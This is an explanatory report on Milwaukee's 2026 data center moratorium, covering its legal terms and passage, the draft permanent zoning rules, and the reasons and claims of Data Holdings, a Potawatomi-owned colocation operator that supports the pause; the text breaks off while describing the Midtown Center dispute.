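# A Milwaukee Data Center Operator's Support for the City's Data Center Moratorium

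## A data center company supports a pause on data centers: the background

Data Holdings, a company that runs a data center on the west side of Milwaukee, Wisconsin, supports the city's pause on data center development. Morales (2026) reported the company's position in *This local data center backs Milwaukee's data center moratorium*, a story for the public radio station WUWM dated 22 October 2026. The Common Council, the city's elected legislature, had approved the pause 13 to 0 nine days earlier. The pause halts most applications to build or enlarge a data center for up to a year while the city writes permanent rules.

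Data Holdings has served businesses, government agencies and other customers from its building at 3135 W. Highland Blvd. since 2013, according to *Potawatomi Plans to Test Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium* (Jannene, 2026). The building belongs to the Forest County Potawatomi Community, a Native American tribe that also has a casino in the city.

Support for a pause from inside the industry is unusual. In May 2026, Civic Media (2026), a Wisconsin radio company, reported that when a city considers a pause, the industry's supporters tend to argue that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, that the country's digital infrastructure depends on them, and that a community that blocks them gives up the benefits. Business groups in Milwaukee made similar arguments. *Commission Endorses Milwaukee Data Center Moratorium After Fiery Hearing* (Jannene, 2026) reported that the Metropolitan Milwaukee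 Association of Commerce and Building Advantage, a construction group, both sent letters opposing the moratorium. Data Holdings also had something to lose, since the pause covers additions to existing data centers as well as new ones.

The terms of the pause make the company's support less surprising. Existing data centers can keep running, while most would-be competitors have to wait. The pause also leaves one route to approval open, and by 9 November the tribe had applied to use it for an expansion.

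### What a data center does

A data center is a building that mainly houses computers and network equipment, along with the power and cooling they need. Kyle Cranmer, director of the Data Science Institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told WUWM that data centers look like very large warehouses and support almost every digital service. Data stored "in the cloud" is kept on machines in these buildings.

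Much of the local argument concerns the equipment that cools the computers and supplies backup power. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. Many data centers remove that heat by evaporating water, while others save water by circulating the same fluid in a closed loop. Air handlers make noise, and so do the backup generators, which burn stored fuel when the grid fails or when staff test them. The usual complaints are about electricity, water, noise and exhaust, and how serious each is depends on the building's size and design.

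Data Holdings is a colocation company, which means it rents out space, power and cooling in a shared data center to customers who bring their own computers. Ryan Brooks, its general manager and chief technology officer, says it has about 80 customers. A hyperscale data center is a very large facility, often a campus of several buildings, that serves one cloud or AI company. No single threshold defines the term. In Arkansas, the City of Little Rock's *Mayor Scott Proposes Stronger Regulations on Data Centers* applied it to operations of 250,000 square feet or more that use over 50 megawatts of power. The Data Holdings building is 46,000 square feet. Colocation describes a way of doing business, while hyperscale mostly describes a size, so a colocation center could also be very big.

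A megawatt is one million watts. It measures the rate at which a building uses electricity, while the total used over time is measured in megawatt-hours. A representative of Cloverleaf, a company that prepares sites for data centers, told the council of Port Washington, a small city north of Milwaukee, that new data centers often use up to 350 megawatts. WPR, the state's public radio network, reported that this would power 280,000 households. The city of Milwaukee has 231,000. By those figures, one megawatt supplies about 800 homes, and a data center at Little Rock's 50-megawatt threshold would use as much electricity as 40,000 homes.

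### Zoning, moratoriums and trust land

Cities control data centers mainly through zoning, the local law that divides a city into districts and sets out what owners may build in each. Within a district, Wisconsin municipalities can regulate land use, the size of buildings and lots, and the distance between a building and its neighbors, according to the City of Madison's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions*. The law firm Boardman Clark calls zoning probably the strongest tool municipalities have for controlling data centers, and says they could use it to prohibit data centers outright under current Wisconsin law.

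Milwaukee's zoning code did not define data centers or treat them as a distinct use of land, which made it hard for the council to restrict them. The moratorium ordinance defined them for the first time.

A moratorium is a "temporary pause or suspension of activity", according to *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), an announcement by Mattoon, a small Illinois city that adopted one in September. In a zoning moratorium, officials stop taking or processing applications for some type of development for a fixed period. Without one, developers could file plans under the old code while the city drafts new rules. Milwaukee had used moratoriums before, most recently in 2023 for vaping and electronic cigarettes.

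The route Milwaukee left open is the detailed planned development, which is zoning written for one site in place of a district's general rules. The owner submits plans, and the public can speak at hearings before the City Plan Commission and the council's zoning committee. The full council then votes. Jannene (2026) reported in *Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium Takes Key Step Forward* that the city's planning manager, Tanya Fonseca, confirmed developers could still ask for one during the pause. The Data Holdings site already has this kind of zoning.

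That site is also trust land, meaning that the US government holds the title for the benefit of a tribe, so it is exempt from property tax. The tribe makes a payment to the city in lieu of taxes, but Jannene ties that payment to the casino. Tax revenue, a standard argument for welcoming data centers, is therefore only a weak argument for this one.

### Why the question came up in 2026

Wisconsin has had data centers for years, but they attracted little notice until recently. In the City of Madison's *Proposal to Establish a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers in Madison*, a cosponsor of the moratorium said that a handful already operated in the city, apparently without trouble, but that the size and number of new proposals had changed.

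Demand for AI and cloud computing is behind the change. The Madison newspaper Isthmus reported that developers had turned to the Midwest because land and electricity cost less there and the Great Lakes are close. It also cited a Bloomberg projection that data centers will account for 8.6% of US electricity demand by 2035, up from 3.5%. State law gave towns little guidance because it mentioned data centers only in connection with a sales tax break.

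Two projects near Milwaukee are local examples of the national trend. Microsoft has built in Mount Pleasant, south of the city, and Vantage Data Centers has bought land for a campus at Port Washington, which appears in the lead photograph of Morales (2026), *'Really frightening': Milwaukee officials consider data center pause, regulations*. Both sites are outside Milwaukee's limits, so the Common Council cannot regulate them. But Jannene reported that Alderman Robert Bauman told the council's zoning committee in October that AI facilities on large rural sites had drawn the opposition. Fonseca does not expect anything that large inside the city, which has too little open land. In *Why We Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers*, Dimitrijevic and Stamper, two sponsors of the pause, treat the issue as one of control and say that the people of Milwaukee, rather than AI or the companies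 that sell it, should decide what comes next.

The city did receive a much smaller proposal. A developer who wanted to convert an empty Walmart at Midtown Center, on the northwest side, included a 19,000-square-foot computing facility in the plan but dropped it by early July after sustained opposition from residents.

By then, other local governments had approved data center moratoriums. Oklahoma City approved one in April and Denver in May. In Wisconsin, Manitowoc County, north of Port Washington on Lake Michigan, approved one in April, according to the Green Bay station WTAQ.

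### How the ordinance passed

Alderwoman Marina Dimitrijevic, the lead sponsor, first made her plans public in December 2025. *Alderwoman Seeks To Regulate Data Centers in Milwaukee* (Jannene, 2025) described a proposal that would start with a "pause" on local development. Jannene later reported that, at a City Plan Commission hearing in June 2026, an alderman told residents who wanted a moratorium that City Attorney Evan Goyke had advised the council it could not impose one because of changes in case law.

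Permanent rules therefore came first, in a draft that dates from 12 May 2026, according to Listening Post's *An ordinance relating to the building of data centers* (2026), an automated digest of city legislation. By late June the draft had seven sponsors, and the City of Milwaukee (2026) put it on the City Plan Commission's agenda for 29 June. The commission did not take it up that day or at its next meeting, on 20 July. By then, Dimitrijevic had narrowed the draft to allow data centers only on land zoned for heavy industry, which cut possible sites from about 2,400 to about 600. The City Attorney's Office decided that a change this large required new public notice.

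With the permanent rules delayed until at least October, Dimitrijevic announced on 24 July that she would also pursue a moratorium. *Milwaukee Will Pursue Data Center Moratorium* (Jannene, 2026) reports that she called it a backup and told colleagues that legal feedback had left her "no choice" but to pursue both. It is unclear how this plan came about after the June advice that a moratorium was impossible. The City Attorney's Office advised that the moratorium, like the permanent rules, would have to go through the full zoning review.

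That advice explains why the committee postponed its vote on the moratorium on Tuesday, 28 July. CBS 58's *Milwaukee Common Council committee postpones vote on proposed data center moratorium* attributed the delay to legal concerns raised by the city attorney, because state law requires a public hearing before the council can approve a pause. The "temporary pause" ordinance, file 251924, was item 17 on the City of Milwaukee's *Zoning, Neighborhoods & Development Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) for that day. The permanent rules, file 260142, were not on the agenda. The delay changed little, since Dimitrijevic had told Jannene four days earlier that she expected no vote at that meeting.

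The moratorium next went to the Zoning Code Technical Committee, an advisory body that reviews changes to the code. It was the only item on the committee's 10 August agenda (City of Milwaukee, *Zoning Code Technical Committee Meeting Agenda*, 2026), and the committee endorsed it that day (Jannene, *Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium Heads To First Public Hearing*, 2026).

The City Plan Commission, the appointed body that advises the council on zoning, held the public hearing on 28 September. After nearly two hours of discussion and testimony, the commission unanimously backed the moratorium. Miston (2026) also reported the approval in *Milwaukee City Plan Commission approves data center moratorium*. Brooks told the commission at the hearing that he supported the pause. Data Holdings had therefore publicly stated its position more than three weeks before the WUWM report and before any council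 vote.

On 6 October the council's Zoning, Neighborhoods and Development Committee endorsed the measure without opposition, and on 13 October the full council passed it 13-0. Two of the fifteen members, Robert Bauman and JoCasta Zamarripa, were excused from the meeting, according to *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium* (Jannene, 2026). Bauman, whose district contains the Data Holdings building, was a sponsor of the ordinance. Mayor Cavalier Johnson also supported the measure.

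The moratorium went through the council on the dates that Dimitrijevic had laid out in July. She had hoped that the permanent rules might reach the council on the same day, but they did not. The Department of City Development, which plans land use for the city, now has to finish them before the pause ends.

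## What Milwaukee's moratorium forbids and allows

As Jannene described the ordinance in September, it bars city departments, boards, commissions, agencies and officers from accepting or processing almost any new application connected with a data center, including requests to construct, enlarge, expand, convert or occupy one. Because it covers conversion and occupancy, the moratorium also applies to projects that need little new construction, such as refitting an empty store or moving computers into a vacant office building.

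The moratorium bars the city from accepting applications as well as approving them. In Wisconsin, a zoning application is subject to the requirements in force when it is submitted, unless the applicant and the local government agree otherwise, according to a case note that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes with section 66.10015 of the state statutes. Boardman Clark says a developer may also gain a right to finish a project despite a later zoning change, typically by applying for a building permit. If Milwaukee had kept taking applications and only delayed its decisions, developers could have filed during the year and claimed the benefit of the old code.

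The reported terms don't limit what existing data centers do inside their current buildings, so an operator could presumably fill empty racks or install computers that draw more power without needing to file an application that the moratorium blocks.

### What counts as a data center

Under the ordinance, a data center is a facility whose primary use is to run, maintain or give access to computers and network equipment that transmit voice, text, video or other data. The definition includes the generators and their fuel, air handlers, water cooling, utility facilities and offices that support the facility.

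As reported, the definition sets no minimum floor area, does not mention electricity use and does not distinguish AI from other computing. Jannene confirmed after the vote that the moratorium applies to facilities of any size. Elsewhere in Wisconsin, the City of Madison paused zoning approvals only for new data centers that are larger than 10,000 square feet and are the main use of their property, so a small computing business could still apply there but would have to wait in Milwaukee. The City of Sheboygan's *Ordinance 1-26-27* (2026), proposed in May, used the same 10,000-square-foot figure.

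### The exceptions

The ordinance excludes server rooms and other data facilities that support a different principal use on the same property. Without that exclusion, the word "primarily" in the definition would make it unclear whether the moratorium applies to a company that keeps its computers in a separate building on its own grounds.

The exception for planned developments is less clear, because reports describe it in two ways. In September Jannene wrote that the ordinance exempted properties "governed by planned development districts", which seems to cover only land that already has such zoning. The October reports describe an exception open to any developer who asks for a detailed planned development. Fonseca, the city's planning manager, confirmed that broader reading on 6 October.

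The two descriptions are compatible if the zoning request comes first. Once a developer obtains planned development zoning, that district governs the property, and the exception can cover the building permits that follow. It is unclear whether the September wording allows the zoning request, since a request to rezone land for a data center is itself an application connected with developing one. Read strictly, the wording would bar the city from accepting the request, but Fonseca's statement is good evidence that the city will accept it. The Department of City Development has since confirmed that it received the Data Holdings application, but that site already had planned development zoning, so the case does not show how the city would treat a developer without it.

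The rule for land that already has this zoning is also somewhat unclear. If an approved plan allows a data center that is still unbuilt, the September wording seems to let the owner build it without another vote, but the October accounts stress hearings and council approval. If the existing plan does not allow the data center, the owner has to seek an amendment, which requires a council vote under either version.

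An amendment listed under Alderman Robert Bauman's name would have added a third exception, for the Forest County Potawatomi Community's data centers on tribal land anywhere in the city, but it was dropped before the vote. The zoning committee did not consider it on 6 October, and by then it no longer appeared in the city's legislative records.

### How long the pause lasts and what law supports it

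The moratorium ends one year after passage, around the middle of October 2027, or earlier if the city amends its zoning code to define and regulate data centers. A definition alone will not end it, since the moratorium itself adds one to the code. Fonseca told the committee that state law would allow a six-month extension if "absolutely necessary", which would carry the moratorium into April 2028. She thought the city was in a good position to have regulations in place within the year.

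The news reports refer to "state law" without naming the statute that authorizes the moratorium. The city may have relied on its general zoning power. Boardman Clark wrote in its May/June 2026 newsletter that most of the zoning rules Wisconsin municipalities had adopted for large data centers were temporary moratoriums.

The other possibility is section 66.1002 of the statutes, which the Wisconsin Legislature created through *2011 Wisconsin Act 144* to deal specifically with development moratoriums. Before then, local governments relied on more general powers. According to the Wisconsin Towns Association's *Exploring Local Moratoria in Wisconsin* (2020), the state Court of Appeals upheld one town's moratorium under the general language of the law on dividing land. Interest groups then failed to agree on a bill, and the Wisconsin Realtors Association eventually got the 2011 act passed.

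Section 66.1002 comes with conditions, which Boardman Clark summarizes:

- The municipality must have a comprehensive plan, be preparing one, or be preparing a significant amendment to one because local conditions have changed substantially.
- It must adopt a resolution stating why it needs the moratorium. One permitted reason is to prevent a shortage or overburdening of public facilities. The other is a significant threat to public health or safety from an activity connected with a rezoning or land division request.
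- A registered engineer or a public health professional must provide a written report that supports that reason.
- The moratorium can last up to 12 months, with one extension of up to six months.

Milwaukee's time limits match this section exactly. The ordinance's stated reasons are also close to the statutory ones, since they include demands on energy and water infrastructure and possible effects on public health and safety.

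The substance of the pause fits section 66.1002 much less well. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Development moratoria* (section 66.1002) defines a development moratorium as one on rezoning or on approving the division of land. Milwaukee's pause does nearly the opposite, blocking ordinary applications while leaving one kind of rezoning open. The City Attorney's Office also sent the measure through the full review for changes to the zoning code. It therefore seems more likely that the council used its zoning power and that the time limits follow section 66.1002, but the reports do not establish this. If section 66.1002 governs, a developer whom the city turned away could ask in a lawsuit whether the council had the required resolution and expert report.

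The 2023 moratorium on vape shops is of little use as a precedent because the city used a simpler procedure. Jannene reported in July 2026 that changes in case law had since left that procedure open to legal challenge, and that the data center pause therefore had to go through the zoning process.

This may also explain why the council adopted a moratorium after hearing in June that it could not. That advice may have concerned only a moratorium of the 2023 kind. *6-Hour Showdown Over Midtown Walmart Ends In No Decision* (Jannene, 2026) also traced the advice to case law.

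At the City Plan Commission hearing on 28 September, Fonseca called the proposed moratorium a "stopgap" for a code that lacked a definition, and Dimitrijevic said it was "not us closing the book".

### The draft permanent rules

The permanent rules, file 260142, would regulate data centers by location and floor area. Dimitrijevic's first version allowed them in every industrial district, but the July version, Substitute B, allows them only on land zoned Industrial Heavy.

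Floor area then determines who has to approve a project. Jannene described three tiers in the initial draft:

| Floor area | Approval needed | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 square feet | No legislative hearing | Closed-loop cooling and compliance with city noise rules |
| 20,001 to 60,000 square feet | Special use approval from the Board of Zoning Appeals | An engineer's report on energy use and noise, and a statement of how the project would benefit the community |
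| More than 60,000 square feet | A site-specific zoning change from the Common Council | Public hearings, including one before the City Plan Commission |

A special use is one that zoning allows only after a public review of each case. The draft treats computing facilities differently when a company builds them inside its own office or industrial complex to support another permitted operation.

Substitute B also added a requirement that developers hold three community meetings with the area's council member. If the City Attorney approves, the draft would also extend two city contracting programs to data centers that receive no subsidy. These programs now apply only to projects with at least $1 million in city subsidy. One generally requires certified small businesses to receive contracts worth at least 25% of a project's value. The other generally requires unemployed or underemployed city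 residents to work at least 40% of the construction hours.

Floor area is easy to check, but it does not reliably indicate how much electricity a building uses. The developer of a 19,000-square-foot computing facility once planned at Midtown Center said it would have drawn nine to ten megawatts. At about 800 homes per megawatt, that is as much electricity as 7,200 to 8,000 homes use. The building would have been small enough for the draft's lightest review, and the draft requires an engineer's report on energy use only above 20,000 square feet.

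The tiers may still change. In July, Dimitrijevic described the revised draft as about "90% there". She had narrowed it because some council districts have far more industrial land than others and could end up with a disproportionate share of data centers. Her own district, which includes part of the port, ranked near the top under the first version. In October she raised the problem again and called industrial zoning one of several approaches the council had explored. Fonseca said at the same meeting that planners were studying noise and air-quality impacts, which could lead to rules based less on floor area. A week later, Jannene described the 20,000-square-foot threshold as part of "an earlier regulatory proposal".

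The draft moved slowly during the autumn. It had not had its public hearing by the end of September, and Jannene still called it a draft on 9 November. Changes to the zoning code go to the City Plan Commission before the council votes. The City of Milwaukee's *City Plan Commission* page shows that the commission met on 19 October, canceled its 9 November meeting and scheduled the next one for 30 November.

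### How the rules apply to four projects

A hospital can still apply to build a server room for its patient records, because the room would support the hospital on the same property. This exclusion from the moratorium has no reported size limit. It would probably not cover a computing center that the hospital built across town, because the center would not be on the same property as the hospital. A hospital that built a large computer hall and rented most of it to other companies would also have trouble showing that the hall supported the hospital.

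Suppose a company wants to build a 19,000-square-foot data center and rent space in it to outside customers. During the pause, the city cannot accept the company's ordinary applications, so the company can proceed only by asking for a planned development. Under the July draft, it could build the same center on Industrial Heavy land without a legislative hearing if the center used closed-loop cooling and met the noise rules. Substitute B's limit on location would bar the center from commercial land despite its small size.

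Fonseca said that existing data centers could not expand during the pause without the necessary zoning approvals. An owner whose land has ordinary district zoning would therefore need a new planned development. An owner who already has one would ask the council to amend it, as Data Holdings has done.

It is unclear how the city would apply the permanent rules' size thresholds to additions. For example, the owner of a 15,000-square-foot data center might propose adding 10,000 square feet. The project would fall in the lowest tier if the city counted only the addition, but the owner would have to go to the Board of Zoning Appeals if the city counted the full 25,000 square feet. Location could also be an obstacle. Boardman Clark notes that a data center that predates a zoning change may continue even if the new rules prohibit it, but an owner outside the Industrial Heavy districts could not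 assume that this protection extends to a larger building.

As Fonseca reads the moratorium, a developer with no existing data center can still apply for a detailed planned development, a type of site-specific zoning, while the pause is in force. The city makes the developer's full plans and written explanation public before the hearings and the council vote.

Until the permanent rules pass, the council will judge such a request without standards written for data centers. The draft rules would require much the same process for buildings over 60,000 square feet, so the pause changes little for the largest projects. It changes the most for small centers on heavy industrial land, which now need a council vote but would need no legislative hearing under the draft.

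## Why Data Holdings says it supports the pause

General manager Ryan Brooks spoke in support of the moratorium at the City Plan Commission hearing on 28 September and described the Data Holdings building as "a public data center, not a hyperscaler", Jannene reported. He contrasted it with the billion-dollar campuses that Microsoft, Oracle and other companies are building, and called it modest in scale, solar powered and a good neighbor. The company also explained its support in the WUWM story by Morales.

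Jannene's account of the hearing does not quote Brooks on why the city needs a pause. Most of the reported remarks are about the company itself, but they suggest that Data Holdings can accept a pause while the city works out rules for the industry because the public is worried about hyperscale campuses, and Data Holdings is a smaller business of a different kind. The company may also hope that the permanent rules will treat the two kinds of business differently, although Jannene does not report that Brooks asked for this.

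The same record can be used to argue against the pause. Joel Roberts, a technology entrepreneur who spoke against it at the hearing, pointed to the Potawatomi data center as one of several Milwaukee already had and said the city was smart enough to manage them. If this building has operated near houses for 13 years without trouble, the city has less reason to stop others like it. Brooks's testimony explains why Data Holdings does not see itself as the moratorium's target, but it gives little reason to halt applications for small data centers.

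### What Brooks means by a public data center

Brooks seems to use "public" to mean that the building is a colocation center, open to many organizations. Data Holdings is a subsidiary of Potawatomi Ventures, the tribe's business arm, and sells its services commercially, so the word does not mean that a government runs the building for residents.

*Data Holdings' Ryan Brooks an early adopter still on the cutting edge*, Kirchen's Milwaukee Business Journal profile from around early 2025, put the company's direct customers at about 50. Hundreds more used the building through managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. Brooks later reported about 80 direct customers. The company may have gained 30 since the profile, or Brooks may have counted differently. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure, because Brooks told Kirchen that he is not allowed to name most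 of the customers.

The State of Wisconsin is an exception, since it has disclosed that it is a customer. In a 19 November press release, *Selected to support UW institutions* (2026), Data Holdings said its work for the state began in 2013 and that it had also served schools, nonprofits, health care organizations and private businesses.

Colocation customers keep their computers in tall metal cabinets. Data Center Map's directory listing, *Data Holdings Data Center*, shows that they can rent part of a cabinet, a whole one, a caged area or a private suite. They can also pay Data Holdings to supply or manage the equipment. Innovations of the World's company profile, *DATA HOLDINGS*, describes packages that combine ordinary colocation with managed storage or outsourced computers. For a small business, the alternative is often a server room in its own office. One customer closed such a room and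 said, in a testimonial on the company's website, that the savings on electricity and air conditioning covered the whole Data Holdings bill. The company chose that testimonial, so it may not be typical.

Data Holdings also sells disaster recovery, in which an organization keeps a second set of its systems and data away from its main site. If a fire or a long power failure stops the main site, staff can switch to the second one. Milwaukee is about 80 miles from Madison, the state capital, so a local accident is unlikely to affect both cities. That would make the building a sensible place for state agencies to keep backups, although the company does not specify in its release which state systems it holds.

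The University of Wisconsin–Madison is moving equipment to Data Holdings from a commercial data center in Fitchburg, a Madison suburb. The UW Board of Regents' *Meeting Book Business & Finance Committee* (2026), prepared for a meeting on 20 August, lists a cost of $17 million and a completion date of December 2027. The university had to plan for a change because its authority to buy services from the current provider expires in January 2029. It wants a secondary site for its most important administrative systems and room for research computing that needs a lot of power in a small space.

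The contract is large for a company of this size. Rob Cramer, the university's chief financial officer, estimated that the arrangement would cost about $60 million over ten years, according to The Madison Focal's *UW-Madison picks Potawatomi-owned company for data center services* (2026). The regents approved the change in August, so Data Holdings had secured or nearly secured the university's business before Brooks testified for the pause.

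Some of the university's research computing will be AI work. The regents' documents mention machine learning and liquid cooling for graphics processing units, the chips that do much of the world's AI computing. Brooks had also told Kirchen that existing customers would need more power for AI. Data Holdings therefore differs from a hyperscaler mainly in size and number of customers, and both kinds of data center can host AI. Brooks later assured Jannene that the company's proposed expansion "isn't a hyperscale AI development," a statement that does not rule out smaller AI systems.

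Tadd Smejkal, who directs systems engineering in the university's information technology division, made a similar distinction in the company's release. Smejkal said using an existing building let the university meet its needs without new construction or a hyperscale AI project.

Data Holdings has also benefited from the hyperscalers that Brooks contrasted it with. Brooks told Kirchen that Microsoft's arrival in southeastern Wisconsin had made the region more credible to the technology industry and would bring Data Holdings customers who would otherwise never have considered the state. Kirchen reported that the company had already seen more interest and some new customers over the previous year. The Microsoft campus is outside Milwaukee, so the city's pause does not threaten this source of business.

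### How the building works

The Forest County Potawatomi built the data center to invest casino profits in another industry. When it opened, Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the building cost $33 million and employed ten people, and that its first major tenant was an Illinois company. It was the first large Native American-owned data center in Wisconsin. The workforce has stayed small, and Kirchen later put Brooks's staff at eight.

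Data Holdings describes a two-story building on a fenced property that it designed as a data center from the start. Electricity reaches the computers by two separate routes from the utility, an arrangement the company calls "2N", meaning twice as much equipment as the load requires. Either route can carry the full load, so the computers keep running if one fails or staff shut it down for repairs. If both utility supplies fail, emergency generators take over. An uninterruptible power supply, normally a bank of batteries, powers the computers while the generators start.

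The company says its customers have had 100% uptime, meaning no interruptions in service, since 2013. It also advertises the building as "Tier III+". On the standard industry scale, Tier III means that staff can maintain any critical part without interrupting the computers. The scale has no "plus" grades, so the plus is marketing. Data Center Map lists the building as Tier 3.

In 2019 Data Holdings finished a new computer suite inside the building. It covers 7,500 square feet and has space for 250 cabinets, each with 2 to 25 kilowatts of power and cooling, according to BizTimes, a Milwaukee business publication. Before opening the suite, staff tested the backup power, distribution equipment and critical cooling at 110% of the design load.

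Those figures allow a wide range of electricity use. The 250 cabinets would draw 0.5 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each and 6.25 megawatts at 25 kilowatts each. Data Center Map lists 8.6 megawatts for the entire building once fully equipped, so most cabinets have to stay well below the maximum. The company's website now offers up to 30 kilowatts per cabinet. At that level, 8.6 megawatts would power about 287 cabinets, not many more than the 2019 suite alone can hold.

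By the earlier estimate of 800 homes per megawatt, 8.6 megawatts would supply about 6,900 homes. That capacity is about one-fortieth of the 350 megawatts that Cloverleaf's representative described as common for new data centers, which supports Brooks's description of the company as modest in scale. But 8.6 megawatts is a listed capacity, and the building could use much less.

The listing also doesn't specify whether the 8.6 megawatts includes cooling. The industry measures this overhead by power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is a building's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Data Holdings advertises a PUE of 1.28. If the computers alone can draw 8.6 megawatts, the building would need about 11 megawatts at full load. If 8.6 megawatts is the total, about 6.7 megawatts would be available for computing.

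The University of Wisconsin–Madison could eventually use a large share of this capacity. In its request for colocation services, UW-Madison asked for about 2.5 megawatts in the first three years, with room to grow to about 5 within five to ten years. It expected some cabinets to need 50 to 70 kilowatts or more within a decade, around twice what Data Holdings now advertises. The final contract may differ from the request.

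Kirchen reported that the building was running at about two-thirds of capacity and Brooks expected it to be full within a year. If capacity here means power and the listed figure is right, about 2.9 megawatts were free at the time. That would have been enough for the university's first 2.5 megawatts, but not for 5. The university chose Data Holdings partly to avoid new construction, but the university's growth may require the company to bring in more power or enlarge the building.

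The building's closed cooling loop contains glycol, which keeps the fluid from freezing in winter and which the company describes as food-safe. Brooks says the building uses water only for ordinary plumbing.

Published descriptions of the building disagree on a few details. The company's website says that it commissioned the center in 2014, but its press releases and nearly all other accounts give 2013 as the opening year. The earlier year is more likely, because commissioning, the testing of equipment, normally comes before opening, and Innovations of the World also dates it to 2013. Kirchen's figure of 50,000 square feet is probably rounded from 46,000, which the company, Jannene and Data Center Map all use. Data Center Map also gives 25,000 square feet of computing floor when the building is fully equipped, while BizTimes's figure of 7,500 square feet covers only the 2019 suite. The $33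 million cost dates from the opening, so it leaves out that suite, which BizTimes described as a multimillion-dollar project.

### Is it a good neighbor?

The best outside evidence comes from Alderman Robert Bauman, whose district includes the building. According to Jannene, Bauman told the zoning committee on 6 October that owner-occupied houses stand 20 feet from the data center and that there had "never been a complaint". Bauman is in a good position to know, since a resident with a noise problem might well call the local alderman. Jannene also wrote in November that the center had operated without controversy for more than a decade.

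Bauman is not a neutral witness, since the dropped amendment to exempt the tribe's data centers was listed under his name. Sound readings at the property line and a log of generator use would also be better evidence than a lack of complaints. Neighbors may put up with some noise without contacting city hall, and exhaust from a generator test can go unnoticed. The company's website mentions emergency generators but not how many there are or how often staff test them. Even so, 13 years without a known dispute is good evidence that the building has not seriously disturbed its neighbors.

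The company also points to its LEED Gold certification. LEED, run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council, rates buildings on environmental responsibility, and Gold is the second-highest of its four levels. Data Center Map also lists the certification. Because an outside body awards it, this claim is easier to check than most of the others. But the rating covers a broad set of features and does not show that a data center is quiet or uses little electricity. The company also says it operates Wisconsin's only LEED Gold colocation center, but the source for that claim is its own press release.

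The evidence on water also comes mostly from the company. Kirchen described the cooling technology as advanced for its time and mentioned a permeable parking lot. Data Holdings says its cooling saves 3.2 million gallons of water a year, or about 8,800 a day. That figure depends on the type of cooling used for comparison, which the release does not specify. The basic claim is plausible for a closed loop, and the city's water bills for the building could confirm it.

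One benefit Data Holdings offers the wider community is free hosting for the nonprofit Milwaukee Internet Exchange. The exchange connects separate networks directly, so traffic between two Milwaukee businesses does not have to travel through Chicago and back. In *Is new home of the Milwaukee Internet Exchange* (2025), Data Holdings announced that it would not charge the exchange for power, space or network connections. Andrew Hoyos, the exchange's managing partner, confirmed in the announcement that the space and power were free. The arrangement probably helps Data Holdings too, because better connections make its building more attractive to customers.

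"Solar powered" is the weakest of Brooks's descriptions. The building has solar panels on the land immediately to its west. Jannene reported that a 2020 zoning amendment allowed the panels and a battery system for five years while the tribe considered how to develop the site. The panels were still there in November 2026, and Jannene did not mention an extension.

The panels can supply only a small part of the electricity a fully equipped building would use. Jannene puts the property at 2.46 acres, or about 10,000 square meters. Modern panels produce roughly 200 watts per square meter in full sun, so covering the entire property, including the roof, would provide about 2 megawatts at best. Nights, clouds and short winter days reduce average output in Wisconsin to around 15% of the maximum, or 0.3 megawatts. That is less than 4% of the building's listed capacity and about an eighth of what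 the university asked for in its first three years. The actual panels cover only part of the property, so they must produce less.

The rest of the electricity has to come from the grid, presumably from We Energies, Milwaukee's electric utility. The two utility feeds that the company advertises to customers are its main source of power, and the panels only reduce how much it buys. Data Holdings could still match its use with solar power from elsewhere, for example by buying renewable energy certificates, which credit the buyer for power that another site feeds into the grid. Its November release mentions investments in "renewable energy initiatives" but gives no amounts.

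## The case made by council members and residents for a pause

Council members, city planners and residents argued for a pause partly because the zoning code had no rules written for data centers and did not guarantee a public hearing before one opened. Alderwoman Marina Dimitrijevic told the zoning committee on 6 October that if the council did nothing, data centers would be "basically unregulated", with "very little public process", Jannene reported.

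The sponsors also argue that data centers could arrive before the city has rules for them. Dimitrijevic began work on permanent rules in 2025, and by July 2026 they still needed legal review and a public hearing. A developer who filed an application in the meantime would generally have kept the benefit of the old code. In July, Dimitrijevic told Jannene that the market was "moving way faster than we can react and regulate". She compared data centers with vape shops, short-term rentals and shared scooters, which the city tried to regulate only after they had spread, and said she was trying to get ahead this time.

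A pause also keeps the choice open, since the council can lift a moratorium at any time but can't easily remove a data center once it is built. In their July op-ed, Dimitrijevic and Stamper used Port Washington as a warning. They wrote that people there "literally get removed from public meetings" and that the community now faces litigation over alleged noise. The op-ed gives no details of either, so it is weak evidence of how data centers affect their neighbors. But Dimitrijevic and Stamper were arguing about procedure, and said that whether one supports the Port Washington project is beside the point.

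Planning manager Tanya Fonseca, who had called the moratorium a "stopgap", made a narrower case in October, telling the committee that the pause was important for getting data centers "defined in the code". The moratorium itself defines them, so the remaining work on noise, energy, water and air quality is the better reason for a full year. Mayor Cavalier Johnson's administration backed the measure at the September hearing, and a spokesperson confirmed the mayor's support on the day of the council vote.

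The case for a pause assumes that someone might apply during the year. In their op-ed, Dimitrijevic and Stamper wrote that data centers like those in Racine and Port Washington use as much energy as an entire city. This is their main example, but it is weakened because Milwaukee has so little open land that it probably has no room for a hyperscale campus, and Fonseca does not expect one there.

Smaller data centers can fit into existing buildings. Jannene pointed to Chicago, where a developer wants to convert several floors of a historic downtown office building into a data center with backup generators on the roof. Chicago's mayor has also called for a moratorium. No one had proposed a data center in downtown Milwaukee by October, but a developer had already tried to put one in a shopping center on the northwest side.

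### The Midtown Center dispute

The Walmart at 5825 W. Hope Ave. closed in 2016. Affordable Family Storage (AFS), a self-storage company, wanted to fill it with storage units, but the City Plan Commission rejected that plan in 2023 at the request of the Department of City Development and the area's alderman, Mark Chambers Jr. In 2026, AFS offered the city a long-term lease for $1 on 51,000 square feet at the front of the building, for a library branch and another community tenant. Under the new plan, the developer Gorman & Company would build 200 affordable apartments on the parking lot, and AFS would put its storage units in the rear of the building.

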